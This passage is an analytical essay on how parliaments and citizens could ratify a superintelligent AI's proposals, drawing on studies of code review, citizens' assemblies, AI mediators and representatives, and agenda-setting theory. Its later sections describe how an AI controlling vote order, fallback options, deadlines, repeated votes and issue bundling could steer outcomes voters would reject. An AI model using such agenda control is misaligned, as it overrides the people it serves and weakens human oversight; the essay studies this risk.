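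Anyone who can object can become very powerful, though. The US Senate confirmed 21,908 nominations in 2024, most of them of military officers. If it had spent all its sitting hours on them, each would have had about two minutes. Instead, it approves officers in long lists. This shortcut is acceptable because any senator can object, but it is quick only when none does. In 2023 one senator, Tommy Tuberville, held up more than 400 promotions for most of the year by objecting, in protest against a Defense Department policy on abortion.

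Some changes take effect before the vote. In the EU's 2019–2024 term, governments provisionally applied 32 of 120 international agreements before Parliament voted on them. The trade agreement with Britain applied from 1 January 2021, but Parliament did not consent until 28 April. By then, a refusal would have disrupted businesses that had already adapted to the new rules. An AI could also release the ageing treatment provisionally, but it would be hard to vote against something millions of people were already taking.

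### What happened when programmers proposed twice as much

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company told his engineers to use AI to double the number of accepted "pull requests" per person within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's code, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

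The company achieved its doubling, with the average developer going from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold because there were also more developers. But the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

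| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total also grew 3.1-fold. Together, these figures imply that about nine times as many pull requests went without any human review. The number that received a written comment from a person grew about 1.7-fold, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. This suggests that each reviewer could carefully review only a limited number of changes, however many were waiting. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

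The usual signs of trouble hardly changed. The share of pull requests that became part of the product fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Perhaps human review had never caught many serious faults, or the AI reviewers caught them instead. But these measures can miss faults nobody has noticed yet, and code that works today but will be hard to change in three years. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. The study is much better evidence about how people's attention changed than about whether that attention was needed.

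Reviewers scrutinised the AI's code about as much as their colleagues' code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with the AI label were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and they took about 20% longer to go from first review to acceptance. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, found a similar pattern in comments. Reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on all kinds of changes, and the rate for other code fell to about the same level as for AI-written code. If a legislature reacted like this, the AI's 3,000 measures would also reduce the scrutiny of bills written by people.

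Light review also occurs outside the one company with an ambitious target. *On Autopilot?* (2026) studied open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to change, and found that 79% of the accepted changes that people had made with AI had no review or comment from anyone else.

The tired voters in Augenblick and Nicholson's study tended to leave things as they were, while the busy reviewers let more changes through. People under pressure probably choose whatever takes least effort. A voter can skip a question or vote for the status quo, but a reviewer who withholds approval has to explain why to a waiting colleague, and this company judged its progress by the number of changes accepted. So overload can speed up or slow down change, depending on which answer is easier to give, and whoever designs the procedure has a good deal of influence over which answer that is.

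Code review is still an imperfect model of lawmaking. Reviewers mainly check whether a change does what its author intended, and everyone involved wants the product to work. Legislators have to decide whether people want the change at all, and they represent people who disagree. A company can also send each pull request to a different reviewer, whereas every member of a parliament is supposed to have a say on every law. Reviewers who come to trust an AI that checks code well may lose little by reading less code, but legislators who approve laws without reading them have given up the decision, even if the laws turn out to be good.

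Mistakes are also easier to undo in software than in law. A programmer can often reverse a bad change the same afternoon, but a parliament that overlooks how the ageing treatment affects offices held for life may never be able to correct the mistake.

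## Which steps of ratification can be sped up, and by whom

A parliament that has no time to read a law could use AI to work faster. How much this helps depends on which steps of the decision take the time. A legitimate decision usually involves giving notice, understanding the proposal, hearing the people it affects, arguing, voting, trying out the change, and allowing appeals.

| Step | What faster computing could shorten | What the step still waits for |
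|---|---|---|
| Giving notice | Writing, translating and sending the announcement | People reading it and making time to respond |
| Understanding | Finding evidence and explaining it | People learning |
| Hearing those affected | Collecting and sorting what they say | People working out how the change affects them |
| Arguing | Summaries and draft compromises | People considering objections and changing their minds |
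| Voting | Counting | The date of the vote, and a campaign before it |
| Trying the change | Forecasts and analysis of results | The results |
| Appeal | Legal research and drafting | Somebody discovering a harm, and judges hearing the case |

The purpose of notice is to let people read the proposal, ask a friend about it and get a day off work for the hearing. A computer can notify every adult in a country within a second, but faster delivery doesn't speed up any of those things.

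Of all the steps, trying the change depends least on computing, because nobody can observe a law's effects before they happen. A superintelligence might forecast those effects well, and twenty regions could each test a different pension law at the same time. A ten-year trial would still take ten years, but people would learn more from it.

Appeals can delay even a clear result. Irish voters approved a constitutional amendment on abortion in May 2018, and the president signed it in September, after the courts rejected challenges to the referendum. Software might have shortened those four months by drafting the legal papers overnight, but it could do little for someone who finds out only years later that a law has harmed her.

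### Sixteen months in British Columbia

In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia asked a citizens' assembly whether to change how it elected its legislature. Officials picked the 160 members largely by lot, including a man and a woman from each of the 79 electoral districts.

| Phase | Dates | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about voting systems, over six weekends | January to March 2004 | 10 weeks |
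| Break | March to May | 6 weeks |
| Fifty public hearings | May and June | 7 weeks |
| Summer, with one weekend meeting | June to September | 11 weeks |
| Deliberation and votes, over six weekends | September to November | 11 weeks |
| Final report, campaign and wait for the referendum | November 2004 to May 2005 | 24 weeks |

The whole assembly met on 13 weekends, or 26 days, over sixteen months. Most of the remaining time either allowed people with jobs and families to take part or was spent waiting for the provincial election, when the referendum was due. The government could have saved months without any AI by paying members to sit full-time and holding a separate referendum. But members would then have had less time to read the roughly 1,600 written submissions and talk to their neighbours about what they had learned.

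The assembly recommended a new voting system by 146 votes to 7. In the referendum 57.7% of voters agreed, but the government had set a threshold of 60%, so the old system stayed. Many voters still knew little about the proposal. The assembly had spent ten weeks teaching its members, while everyone else had to rely on leaflets and the news. AI may help most here, because it could give every voter a patient tutor. Learning would still take each voter some evenings, and the tutor would have many chances to influence what they conclude.

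### What law gains from delay

The political theorist William Scheuerman argues in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004) that the separation of powers depends on a division of time among the branches. Legislatures make general rules for the future and need to deliberate slowly, courts judge what has already happened, and the executive deals with the present. When society speeds up, general rules go out of date sooner and legislatures hand more discretion to the executive, because it can act fastest. On this account, a rapid series of inventions would move power from parliaments to ministers even if nobody amended the constitution. Scheuerman looks for reforms that would help legislatures keep up, rather than concluding that society should simply slow down.

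Jacob Gersen and Eric Posner, in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions* (2007), treat delay as a tool that lawmakers can use well or badly. The timing of a law affects who benefits from it and who bears its burdens, so rules about timing can restrain legislators from acting in haste or in their own interest. The 27th Amendment to the US Constitution, for example, delays any change in congressional pay until after the next House election. Members can still vote for a raise, but voters get a chance to remove them before it takes effect.

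A similar rule could stop a parliament from approving the AI's larger changes and putting them into effect before voters could react. But if the ageing treatment were delayed worldwide, tens of millions more people would die for each extra year of waiting. Legislators can also set their own timing rules aside. The US House normally gives members 72 hours to read a bill, but it waived this rule for the 5,593-page appropriations act of December 2020.

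### What delay costs, and what haste costs

Delay can also prolong injustice by giving officials who lose in court most of what they wanted. In 1954 the US Supreme Court ruled that racial segregation in state schools was unconstitutional, and a year later it told school authorities to comply "with all deliberate speed". In the 1963–64 school year, only about 1% of black children in the eleven former Confederate states attended school with white children.

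Slow consultation can hurt people even when everyone involved means well. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States revised its rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and advocates gave their views over many rounds, and doctors and patient groups widely praised the result. But the revision took twenty years, during which patients waited for kidneys under the rules people were objecting to.

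Institutions can move much faster when their members want to. In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Less than four weeks later, parliament voted 119 to 1 to ban most semi-automatic weapons, after giving the public only a few days to comment. In the United States, both chambers of Congress passed the final version of the Patriot Act within three days of its introduction in October 2001. The government later used one section of the act to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public learned of this in 2013, and Congress ended the practice in 2015.

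Fast procedures save time mostly by giving legislators less time to understand a bill and hear from people about it. That did less damage with New Zealand's gun ban than with the Patriot Act. New Zealanders had argued about gun laws for decades and already knew roughly what a ban would do, while few American legislators had had time to work out how officials might use the Patriot Act. A superintelligence's inventions would usually be new to everyone, so parliaments would have little earlier debate to draw on.

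### AI as a mediator

Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is meant to help with the arguing. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports tests with 5,734 participants. Each member of a small group wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then wrote many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system counted these predicted rankings as votes and showed the group the winning statements. Members ranked those themselves, criticised their favourite, and then ranked revised versions.

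*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were also less divided afterwards, whereas *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* found no such effect when people only shared their opinions. The AI's first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, and its revised statements gave minorities somewhat more weight.

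The machine wrote its statements in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. But a round on a single question lasted about 15 minutes, and people must have spent most of that time reading, writing and ranking, so even instant statements would hardly have shortened it. The bigger gain might be in scale, because Tessler and colleagues think such a system could in principle mediate among very large groups.

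A statement that everyone accepts may also settle very little. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of turning many opinions into one statement, and found that none was best at both representing the participants and being specific enough to act on. Everyone in a dispute over the ageing treatment might agree that it should arrive "responsibly", but that wouldn't tell a clinic when it could offer the treatment. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* relays Volpe's objection that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. A system that searches for agreement may therefore hinder the open argument it is supposed to help.

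### AI as a representative

AI could save far more time if it took part in people's place. *Generative Social Choice*, by Sara Fish and colleagues (2023), supplies some of the theory. Ordinary voting theory assumes a fixed list of options, whereas Fish and colleagues use a language model to write new options and predict how strongly each person would agree with them.

Suppose 100 people write about the ageing treatment and the process must produce five statements. It finds a statement that 20 people would all strongly support, sets those people aside, and repeats the search among the remaining 80. If 60 people want the treatment now, 20 want pension reform first and 20 reject it, the first group gets three statements and each of the others gets one. There is a proof that, if the model writes and predicts perfectly, no 20 people with a shared view can all end up with statements that suit them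 clearly worse than another statement they could have had.

That guarantee covers a summary of opinions people have already given. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) considers a regulator that uses such methods to guess what the public would approve. The paper objects that representatives who extrapolate from old preferences are accountable to no one, and that the method assumes preferences don't change.

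Their own proposal still relies on extrapolation. They imagine a company's AI obtaining permits for a project that displaces many people before those people can respond democratically. AI representatives would negotiate for the public at the same speed, using a structured record of people's values to work out suitable responses to new situations without polling anyone at the time. In one method for building the record, a language model interviews people about a hard choice and asks what they would pay attention to in making it. Participants then judge whether someone becomes wiser by moving from one such consideration to another.

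For the ageing treatment, "release it now" would be a preference, while attention to whether sick people can decide about their own bodies would be a value. A representative could apply the value to treatments not yet invented. When researchers tried the interview method on a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its results were fair, even if their own values had not won. This is encouraging, but they were judging only the process they had just taken part in, not what a representative might later do with their values. Edelman and colleagues want representatives to give reasons that people can audit, but they leave open how such a system could stay legitimate at speeds that rule out human oversight.

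### How well AI predicts people so far

Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, trained language models on the policy choices of half of a group of 267 Brazilians. The models then predicted the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political leaning. The best model correctly predicted 76.7% of choices between two proposals, where guessing would be right about half the time. Predictions were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives, and for people with a college education than for those without. Newer models might well do better. But the study didn't test the models on new proposals, because every proposal came from the same list of 67.

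Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested whether AI agents change their minds as people do. In 2017 a South Korean panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among members who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after studying the issue and 59.2% after a three-day session. The researchers built 498 agents from real survey records and had them debate in groups of six. With each of the six language models tested, most of the agents that took a side ended up supporting a halt to construction.

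The results were similar when each agent argued alone, without seeing what the others wrote. In separate debates on other policy questions, agents answered one another respectfully and gave reasons for both sides. So a convincing debate between AI representatives is poor evidence that the people they represent would have reached the same view. The agents knew only five facts about each person and their debate was much more limited than the real session, so representatives that knew people well might do better. A superintelligence might do better still, but people would need a way to check whether it did.

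### Testing a representative on a new question

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defines a good representative by its effect on the outcome, so it does not have to say what its constituent would have said. AI representatives are faithful if, when they replace some or all of the participants, the expected value of the outcome to those participants stays close to what it would be if they all took part themselves. This must hold under every decision procedure in the test.

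The test should include procedures with small groups, where one participant can change the outcome. In a referendum with millions of voters, a representative that always voted against its constituent would pass the test, because its vote would almost never change the result.

Overall accuracy can also mislead. Suppose 48% of people support a change and 52% oppose it. If an AI predicts 90% of supporters correctly but only 60% of opponents, it is right about 74% of people, yet its predictions put support at 64%. If it were right about 74% of each group, they would put support at 49%, correctly showing a majority against the change. Uneven errors like those in the Brazilian study can therefore distort a result much more than the overall accuracy suggests.

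People may not yet have an opinion to predict on a question they have never considered. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges, who must extend past rulings to cases nobody foresaw. It cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that rules for the future suffer from our ignorance of facts and our uncertainty about what we want. A superintelligence could remove much of the ignorance. But someone who has never considered whether judges who don't age should have to retire may form an opinion only by arguing about it, and might form a different one by arguing with different people.

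The best evidence would come from forecasts that the AI makes before people deliberate. The AI would seal its forecast on a new question, and a random sample of its constituents would then study and debate the question without seeing the forecast. Someone other than the AI would compare the forecast with the panel's conclusion. A second panel on the same question would show how much the result depends on who takes part. If the panels disagreed, the AI should have predicted that the public had no settled view.

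People could run a fair number of these tests. If 300 randomly chosen forecasts all proved right, they could be about 95% confident that the AI was wrong on no more than 1% of such questions. 300 assemblies of 160 members each would need 48,000 people, slightly more than 1% of British Columbia's population in 2004. But the assemblies would take months, so the AI's decisions would have to wait for them or take effect unchecked. And if the AI decided 3,000 measures a year, a 1% error rate would mean 30 wrong decisions, and one of them might concern offices held for life.

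### Who checks the representatives

If AI representatives ratify an AI's proposals, predicted consent replaces actual consent, much as in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. The representatives may not even provide an independent check. Suppose they wrongly accept one bad proposal in twenty, and their mistakes are independent from one version of a proposal to the next. An AI that submits sixty bad rewrites of a rejected proposal then has about a 95% chance of getting at least one accepted, even if it was only trying to meet their objections.

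Someone must also decide how often people check, which brings back the regress of pace. If people check every month, changes have to pause often or go ahead before the check. If they check every ten years, they might spend nine years under a decision they would have rejected.

People may also not check, even when they have the chance. Habermolt is a public website where AI agents interview users and then deliberate on their behalf. Users get a weekly email asking them to review something their agent has done. Low and colleagues found that only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion that an agent hosted by the site had given in their name. The others may have been satisfied, or may not have cared much about an experimental website. But the agents' opinions were more alike when they had not interviewed the user about the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions given without an interview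 on the topic opened with the same phrase, which suggests that the model's tendencies were replacing the users' views.

Defenders of AI representatives can reply that elected politicians already decide most questions without asking voters. Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that he owed them his judgement and would betray them if he gave it up for their opinion. In 1780, facing defeat, he withdrew from the election. A government can clearly be legitimate without consent to each law, and people could elect and dismiss an AI representative too. Such a representative might be especially useful to people who would otherwise have no say. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) describes a test that used more than 50,000 AI personas to estimate how abstainers would have voted. AI representation worked better for abstainers than for arbitrary voters, although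 some people abstain on purpose.

The comparison with politicians is weaker at high speed. If a legislature decides 150 measures a year and faces an election every four years, voters judge it on 600 measures. An AI representative that decided 3,000 measures a year would decide 12,000 between elections. To judge it on 600 at a time, people would have to vote about every ten weeks. Faster computing does little to shorten an election campaign.

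Members of a parliament also make different mistakes, and their rivals have good reason to expose those mistakes. Copies of one AI would tend to make the same mistake. Using several models may not be enough to prevent this, since all six in the Korean test ended up on the wrong side.

Burke offered his own judgement, so a voter could tell him he was wrong. An AI that claims to know what its constituent would think after reflection can treat her disagreement as a sign that she hasn't reflected enough. She therefore needs to be able to overrule it without proving its forecast wrong. If the AI has voted for a twenty-year review of the ageing treatment, the 88-year-old woman should be able to cancel that vote by saying no. For her refusal to count, the AI would have to tell her about the vote in advance and wait for her answer.

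## How the order and timing of proposals decide the result

A voter who can refuse a proposal still doesn't choose what she is asked, or what happens if she refuses. Suppose the AI could give the 88-year-old woman the treatment next month, but asks her only whether she wants it in a year or never. She will say yes to a year. The agenda-setter is whoever decides which proposals people vote on, in what order and when. The reversion point is what happens if people reject a proposal or make no decision. Together, they can determine the pace of change even if every vote is free and honestly counted.

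### Take it or leave it

Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978) provides the standard model of this power. It was designed for places where officials propose a budget and residents can only accept or reject it, but it works just as well for a vote on the pace of change.

Let 0 mean no change and 10 mean everything the AI can supply, as fast as it can supply it. Today's pace is 2, and it continues if the vote fails. The median voter wants 4. Everyone prefers whichever of two paces is closer to the one they want. The AI thinks 10 would be best for people.

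If the AI proposes 10, the median voter votes no, because 10 is six points from her preferred pace of 4 and 2 is only two points away. Everyone who wants a slower pace than she does also votes no, so the proposal fails. If the AI proposes 6, she is indifferent, because 6 and 2 are equally far from 4. If she votes yes when indifferent, the proposal passes, because everyone who wants a faster pace than she does also votes yes. It passes even though a majority would have preferred 4, which nobody proposed.

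Now suppose that rejection would stop all change, so the reversion point is 0. The median voter would then accept a pace of 8. In general, if she wants a pace of *m* and the reversion point *r* is lower, the AI can get any pace up to 2*m* − *r* approved.

| Pace if voters reject the proposal | Fastest pace the AI can win |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 |

An AI that wanted a slow pace would need the opposite threat, a fast default. If changes took effect at a pace of 7 unless people agreed otherwise, an AI that thought 0 was best could get them to agree to 1.

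Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on a new one, although the best size for a new bridge doesn't depend on how bad the old one was. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve a new one that they all think is too expensive.

The order of two votes can also change the reversion point of the later one. Suppose the AI puts pension reform to a vote before the ageing treatment. Voters who reject the reform keep the present system, which works while people still age, so the AI has to offer something they like better. If people have already approved the treatment, rejecting the reform would leave pension funds to run out of money, so voters would accept a much worse reform to avoid that.

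### Oregon's school budgets

Oregon offered a way to test the model. School officials there proposed each year's budget, and residents voted on it if it exceeded a threshold set by state law. The threshold was based on the district's 1916 spending and grew by 6% a year, so officials in the 1970s could not change it. In many districts it was too low to run the schools, and some districts closed their schools for several months after residents rejected a budget.

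If officials use a bad fallback as a threat, we would expect them to ask for more where the fallback is worse. *If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) found this pattern among 111 districts that voted in 1971. It estimates that a district needed a fallback of about $211 a pupil to keep its schools open. Officials in districts just below that line proposed budgets about 14% larger than officials in districts just above it, though the plausible range is roughly 4% to 25%.

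Voters' ignorance of state grants helped the officials more than the threat did. Residents voted as if the grants, which averaged $229 a pupil, did not exist, and this raised proposed spending by about 30%.

Officials could also hold another vote if their budget failed. Of the 42 districts whose first budget failed, 16 put the same budget to a second vote and three proposed a larger one. All 42 passed a budget by the fourth attempt. Ladha and colleagues suggest that people who feared a closure were more likely to turn out for the later votes. The original model predicted that officials would plan to ask for less each time, but the data gave little support for this.

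*Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* found that in Oregon votes from 1981 to 1986, large districts used low fallback budgets and implied threats of closure to get more spending than residents wanted. The evidence comes from one state and one kind of vote, and a 14% increase is far smaller than the jump from 4 to 6 or 8 in the example. But school officials had to guess how people would vote, while a superintelligence might predict the vote closely enough to ask for almost exactly the most that people would accept.

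### Three paces and three winners

When people vote once on options along a single scale, the median voter at least limits what the AI can get. That limit can disappear when they vote several times. Suppose three equal blocs of voters are choosing between a slow, a medium and a fast pace.

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Slow | Medium | Fast |
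| Moderate | Medium | Fast | Slow |
| Impatient | Fast | Slow | Medium |

The impatient bloc wants to get the upheaval over with, but would rather keep its present life than spend decades adjusting. Two of the three blocs prefer slow to medium, two prefer medium to fast, and two prefer fast to slow. So whichever pace people get, a majority would vote to replace it with another. If the AI holds two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option in the second, there are three possible orders.

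| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow against medium | Slow | Slow against fast | Fast |
| Medium against fast | Medium | Medium against slow | Slow |
| Fast against slow | Fast | Fast against medium | Medium |

The option that the AI holds back until last always wins.

This assumes that people vote for whichever of the two options they prefer. Suppose instead that they look ahead, and know that the winner of slow against medium will face fast. Fast would beat slow but lose to medium, so the cautious bloc should vote for medium in the first round even though it prefers slow, and medium wins overall. The option held back until last now always loses, but each order still has a different winner. The AI can therefore choose the result by choosing the order, as long as it knows whether people are looking ahead.

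Many theorists argued that strategic voting of this kind considerably reduces an agenda-setter's power. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* argues that they considered only one type of agenda. The agenda-setter's power grows again when they can use every type that common parliamentary practice allows.

A cycle can't occur if everyone prefers whichever pace is closer to their own ideal, as in the example with the scale from 0 to 10. The impatient bloc makes one possible here by ranking medium last. Political theorists disagree about how often real electorates cycle. Ingham (2013) thinks Gerry Mackie, who doubts that cycles are common, greatly overstates his case, and sees no solid evidence that deliberation eliminates them. But Ingham finds cycles most troubling for kinds of democracy that give ordinary citizens a limited role. A public that only answers the AI's questions would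 have a very limited role.

### McKelvey's theorem

A vote on the speed of the ageing treatment usually also settles who gets it first, who pays for it and what happens to pensions. When a vote covers several issues, cycles are very hard to avoid. In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that, apart from rare special cases, no proposal on two or more issues can beat every other. Whoever orders the votes can then move the outcome from any starting point to any other through a series of proposals, each of which wins a majority against the one before.

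McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extends a slightly weaker version of this result to almost any preferences, so long as no two voters want exactly the same things. The votes can even lead to an outcome that everybody likes less than an available alternative. Suppose three regions of equal size are due to get the treatment in three years, and the AI proposes three changes in turn.

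| Plan | Wait in the north | Wait in the centre | Wait in the south | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years | |
| First change | 2 years | 2 years | 8 years | North and centre |
| Second change | 12 years | 1 year | 7 years | Centre and south |
| Third change | 11 years | 12 years | 6 years | North and south |

Each change shortens the wait in two regions, so each passes. After the third change, every region waits longer than under the original plan.

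Feld, Grofman and Miller show that the power to set the agenda has limits, because it is much easier to lead voters towards the centre of opinion than away from it. Plausible sequences of votes will therefore probably end near the centre. This is reassuring about a committee that holds a handful of votes, but it may be less reassuring about an AI that can plan thousands of them.

### Voters who can see what is coming

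Voters in the three regions could have refused the first change if they had foreseen the third. But Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) find in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* that foresight often doesn't protect people.

In the model, one agenda-setter proposes a plan, and voters choose between it and the current plan. The winner becomes the current plan, and this repeats for a fixed number of rounds. Only the plan that wins the last round takes effect. The agenda-setter can adapt each proposal to the votes so far, but can't commit in advance to future proposals. Voters know all this and reason correctly about what will follow.

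One of their examples has four policies and three voters. Here the policies can represent plans for the ageing treatment that differ in date, price and who gets it first.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | W | X | Y | Z |
| Voter 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Voter 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

Plan Z is in place, and all three voters prefer it to W, the AI's favourite, so W would lose a direct vote three to none. But if there are three rounds, the AI can propose Y, then X, then W, and win every vote.

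Voter 1 likes Y least of all, yet she votes for it in the first round because she is looking ahead to the final result. In the last round, the AI will propose whichever plan it likes best among those that can beat the current one. That is W if the current plan is X, X if it is Y, and Y if it is Z. Working backwards, voter 1 can tell that accepting Y now will lead to W two rounds later, while rejecting it will lead to X. She and voter 3 both prefer W to X, so they vote yes. They vote yes in the next two rounds by the same reasoning.

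All three voters would have been happier if they had agreed to reject everything. But voters 2 and 3 both prefer Y to Z, so they would accept Y in the last round, and voter 1 knows this. Ali and colleagues note that voters might do better by forming blocs, but they don't say how much better.

Their general result says that with enough rounds the agenda-setter gets her favourite outcome, or something very close to it, whatever plan was in place at the start. It needs several conditions:

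- Only the agenda-setter can make proposals.
- She and the voters know what everyone wants.
- Everyone knows, at least near the end, which round will be the last.
- For every plan except her favourite, some other plan appeals more to both her and a majority.

The last condition fails when the decision is about a single scale. In the example where the AI could win a pace of 6, it would be stuck at 6 even after a hundred rounds, because no majority would go higher. But the condition almost always holds when a decision covers three or more separate issues and people judge plans by how close they come to their ideal. It also holds whenever the agenda-setter can move money or other benefits from one group to another, unless some voter has a veto. With such transfers and no veto, three rounds are enough under any rule that requires two-thirds of the votes or less, and ten are enough if a proposal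 needs 90 votes out of 100.

This gives an agenda-setter a reason to bundle issues even when bundling saves no time. An AI that could get a pace of only 6 approved in a vote on speed alone might get 10 approved by adding compensation for some voters and new taxes on others.

These theorems assume that voters reason perfectly and that the agenda-setter knows everyone's preferences. Real voters don't reason perfectly, and real agenda-setters don't know everyone's preferences, which is one reason party leaders lose votes. A superintelligence that could predict people well would come much closer to meeting the theorems' conditions than any party leader has.

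### Speed, stamina and small steps

The number of rounds before a deadline depends on how long each one takes. A parliament that needs a month for each vote can hold twelve votes in a year, while AI representatives voting once a minute could hold more than 500,000. Replacing slow human voters with fast AI ones would relieve the backlog of proposals, but it could also give the agenda-setter all the rounds it needs.

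More rounds help the agenda-setter only if the rounds eventually end. Ali and colleagues compare their result with earlier models in which voters can reconsider a plan for ever. Under those models, the AI in the four-plan example could get no further than Y. A majority prefers Y to W, and it would refuse to move to X because it would expect the AI to go on from X to W. An agenda-setter therefore gains from a deadline and may invent one, perhaps by declaring a crisis. With the ageing treatment, the AI would hardly need to invent one, since people die every day that the argument continues.

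Stamina matters when a proposal can be put to a vote again after it fails. In Oregon, a yes vote settled the budget for the year, while a no vote usually led to another vote, so supporters needed to win only once. State law allowed at most eight votes a year. Without such a limit, an AI could keep calling votes until opponents stayed home, since it would never lose interest or run out of campaign money.

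A large change can also pass as a series of small ones. People who would reject W in a direct vote may accept each step towards it, because they compare each step with the last one that passed. Suppose a parliament would refuse to release the ageing treatment to everyone at once. It might still approve it for people who are about to die. It might then extend it to everyone over 80, because it seems cruel to wait until they are dying, and later to everyone over 60, because it seems arbitrary to stop at 80. After a few years everybody would have the treatment without parliament ever having voted on whether to release it to everyone.

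Going step by step is often wise, because people learn from the first patients and pension funds get time to adapt. It becomes a problem when voters see only the next step and the AI sees the whole series. If the AI showed them the likely final result before the first vote, they could at least decide whether to start. But in the example with four plans, the voters already knew where the votes would lead, and knowing didn't help them.

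### An agenda-setter that means well

An agenda-setter can shift the result even with unselfish motives. Romer and Rosenthal's typical agenda-setter is a school superintendent, who may sincerely believe that spending more on his schools would be good for the community. The model requires only that he wants to spend more than the median voter does. An AI that wants a faster pace of change because it would save lives is in the same position.

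A well-meaning AI could decide not to use its power. On the scale from 0 to 10, it could propose a pace of 4, which would pass and which no other pace could beat. This deference is demanding, but it is clear what it requires. The AI would have to put the voters' judgement above its own estimate of how many people a pace of 6 would save.

When the votes form a cycle, an AI with no favourite of its own still has to choose which vote comes first, and every order favours one of the blocs. It could look for a fair way to pick the winner, but fair methods can produce different winners. Suppose the cautious bloc has 40% of the voters, the moderate bloc 35% and the impatient bloc 25%. If the AI gives each pace two points for a first choice and one for a second, medium wins. If it compares the paces head to head and ignores the narrowest result, which is fast beating slow by 60 to 40, the winner is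 slow. Both are respectable voting rules, and the AI would know which pace each would produce before it chose between them.

Asking people to vote on the order wouldn't solve the problem. The blocs would rank the orders by the results they expected, so that vote would cycle too. The regress of pace therefore arises even without delay or a shortage of information.

Rosenthal (2012) writes in *The Setter Model* that voting is "invariably subject to an element of agenda control". A well-meaning AI can avoid exploiting that control and tell people when a different order of proposals would have changed the result. But it can't eliminate the control, which leaves the question of whether someone else should hold it.

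### Letting other people make proposals

If any member of parliament can propose an amendment, someone will propose replacing a pace of 6 with 4, and the amendment will pass. Residents of Oregon could not propose amendments. Garrett and McCubbins, in *When Voters Make Laws*, describe the same difficulty with local bond measures, where voters who think a measure is too large may have to choose between it and overcrowded schools.

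Amendments work less well when several issues are at stake, because majority preferences can cycle, so that for any amendment that passes, there is another that can defeat it. Debate then stops because time runs out, and whoever makes the last proposal gains power. Ali and colleagues mention an earlier model of spending on local projects in which proposers take turns and the final one is effectively a dictator. Members would also need time to amend thousands of measures and enough knowledge to improve them. Many would probably ask the AI to draft their amendments.

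Parliament could instead vote on one issue at a time, so that nobody can use pensions to win support for an early release date. Shepsle examined this approach in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979), in response to McKelvey. Voting this way restores some stability, but it suits issues that people can judge separately. Someone who would accept an early release only if the pension age rises can't express that in a vote on the release date alone, and may vote differently depending on which issue comes first.

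Rival proposers can have much the same effect as amendments. If one AI offers 6, another can offer 5, and a third can offer 4. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether such competition would bring the result to what the median voter wants or leave the agenda-setter some power. If all the rival AIs come from the same company, they may make the same proposal. The rules for taking turns also matter. In *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining*, Ali, Bernheim and Fan study bargaining over how to divide a benefit. They find that if members can rule out enough of the possible next proposers one round ahead, the first proposer gets everything. So a published rota, which looks fair, could give the first AI on the list most of the power.

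### Drawing lots or putting people in charge of the calendar

A lottery could decide the order of votes. If three equal blocs voted without looking ahead, a slow, medium or fast pace would each win a third of the time. Nobody could steer the result by choosing the order, and people could check the draw if they ran it themselves with numbered balls.

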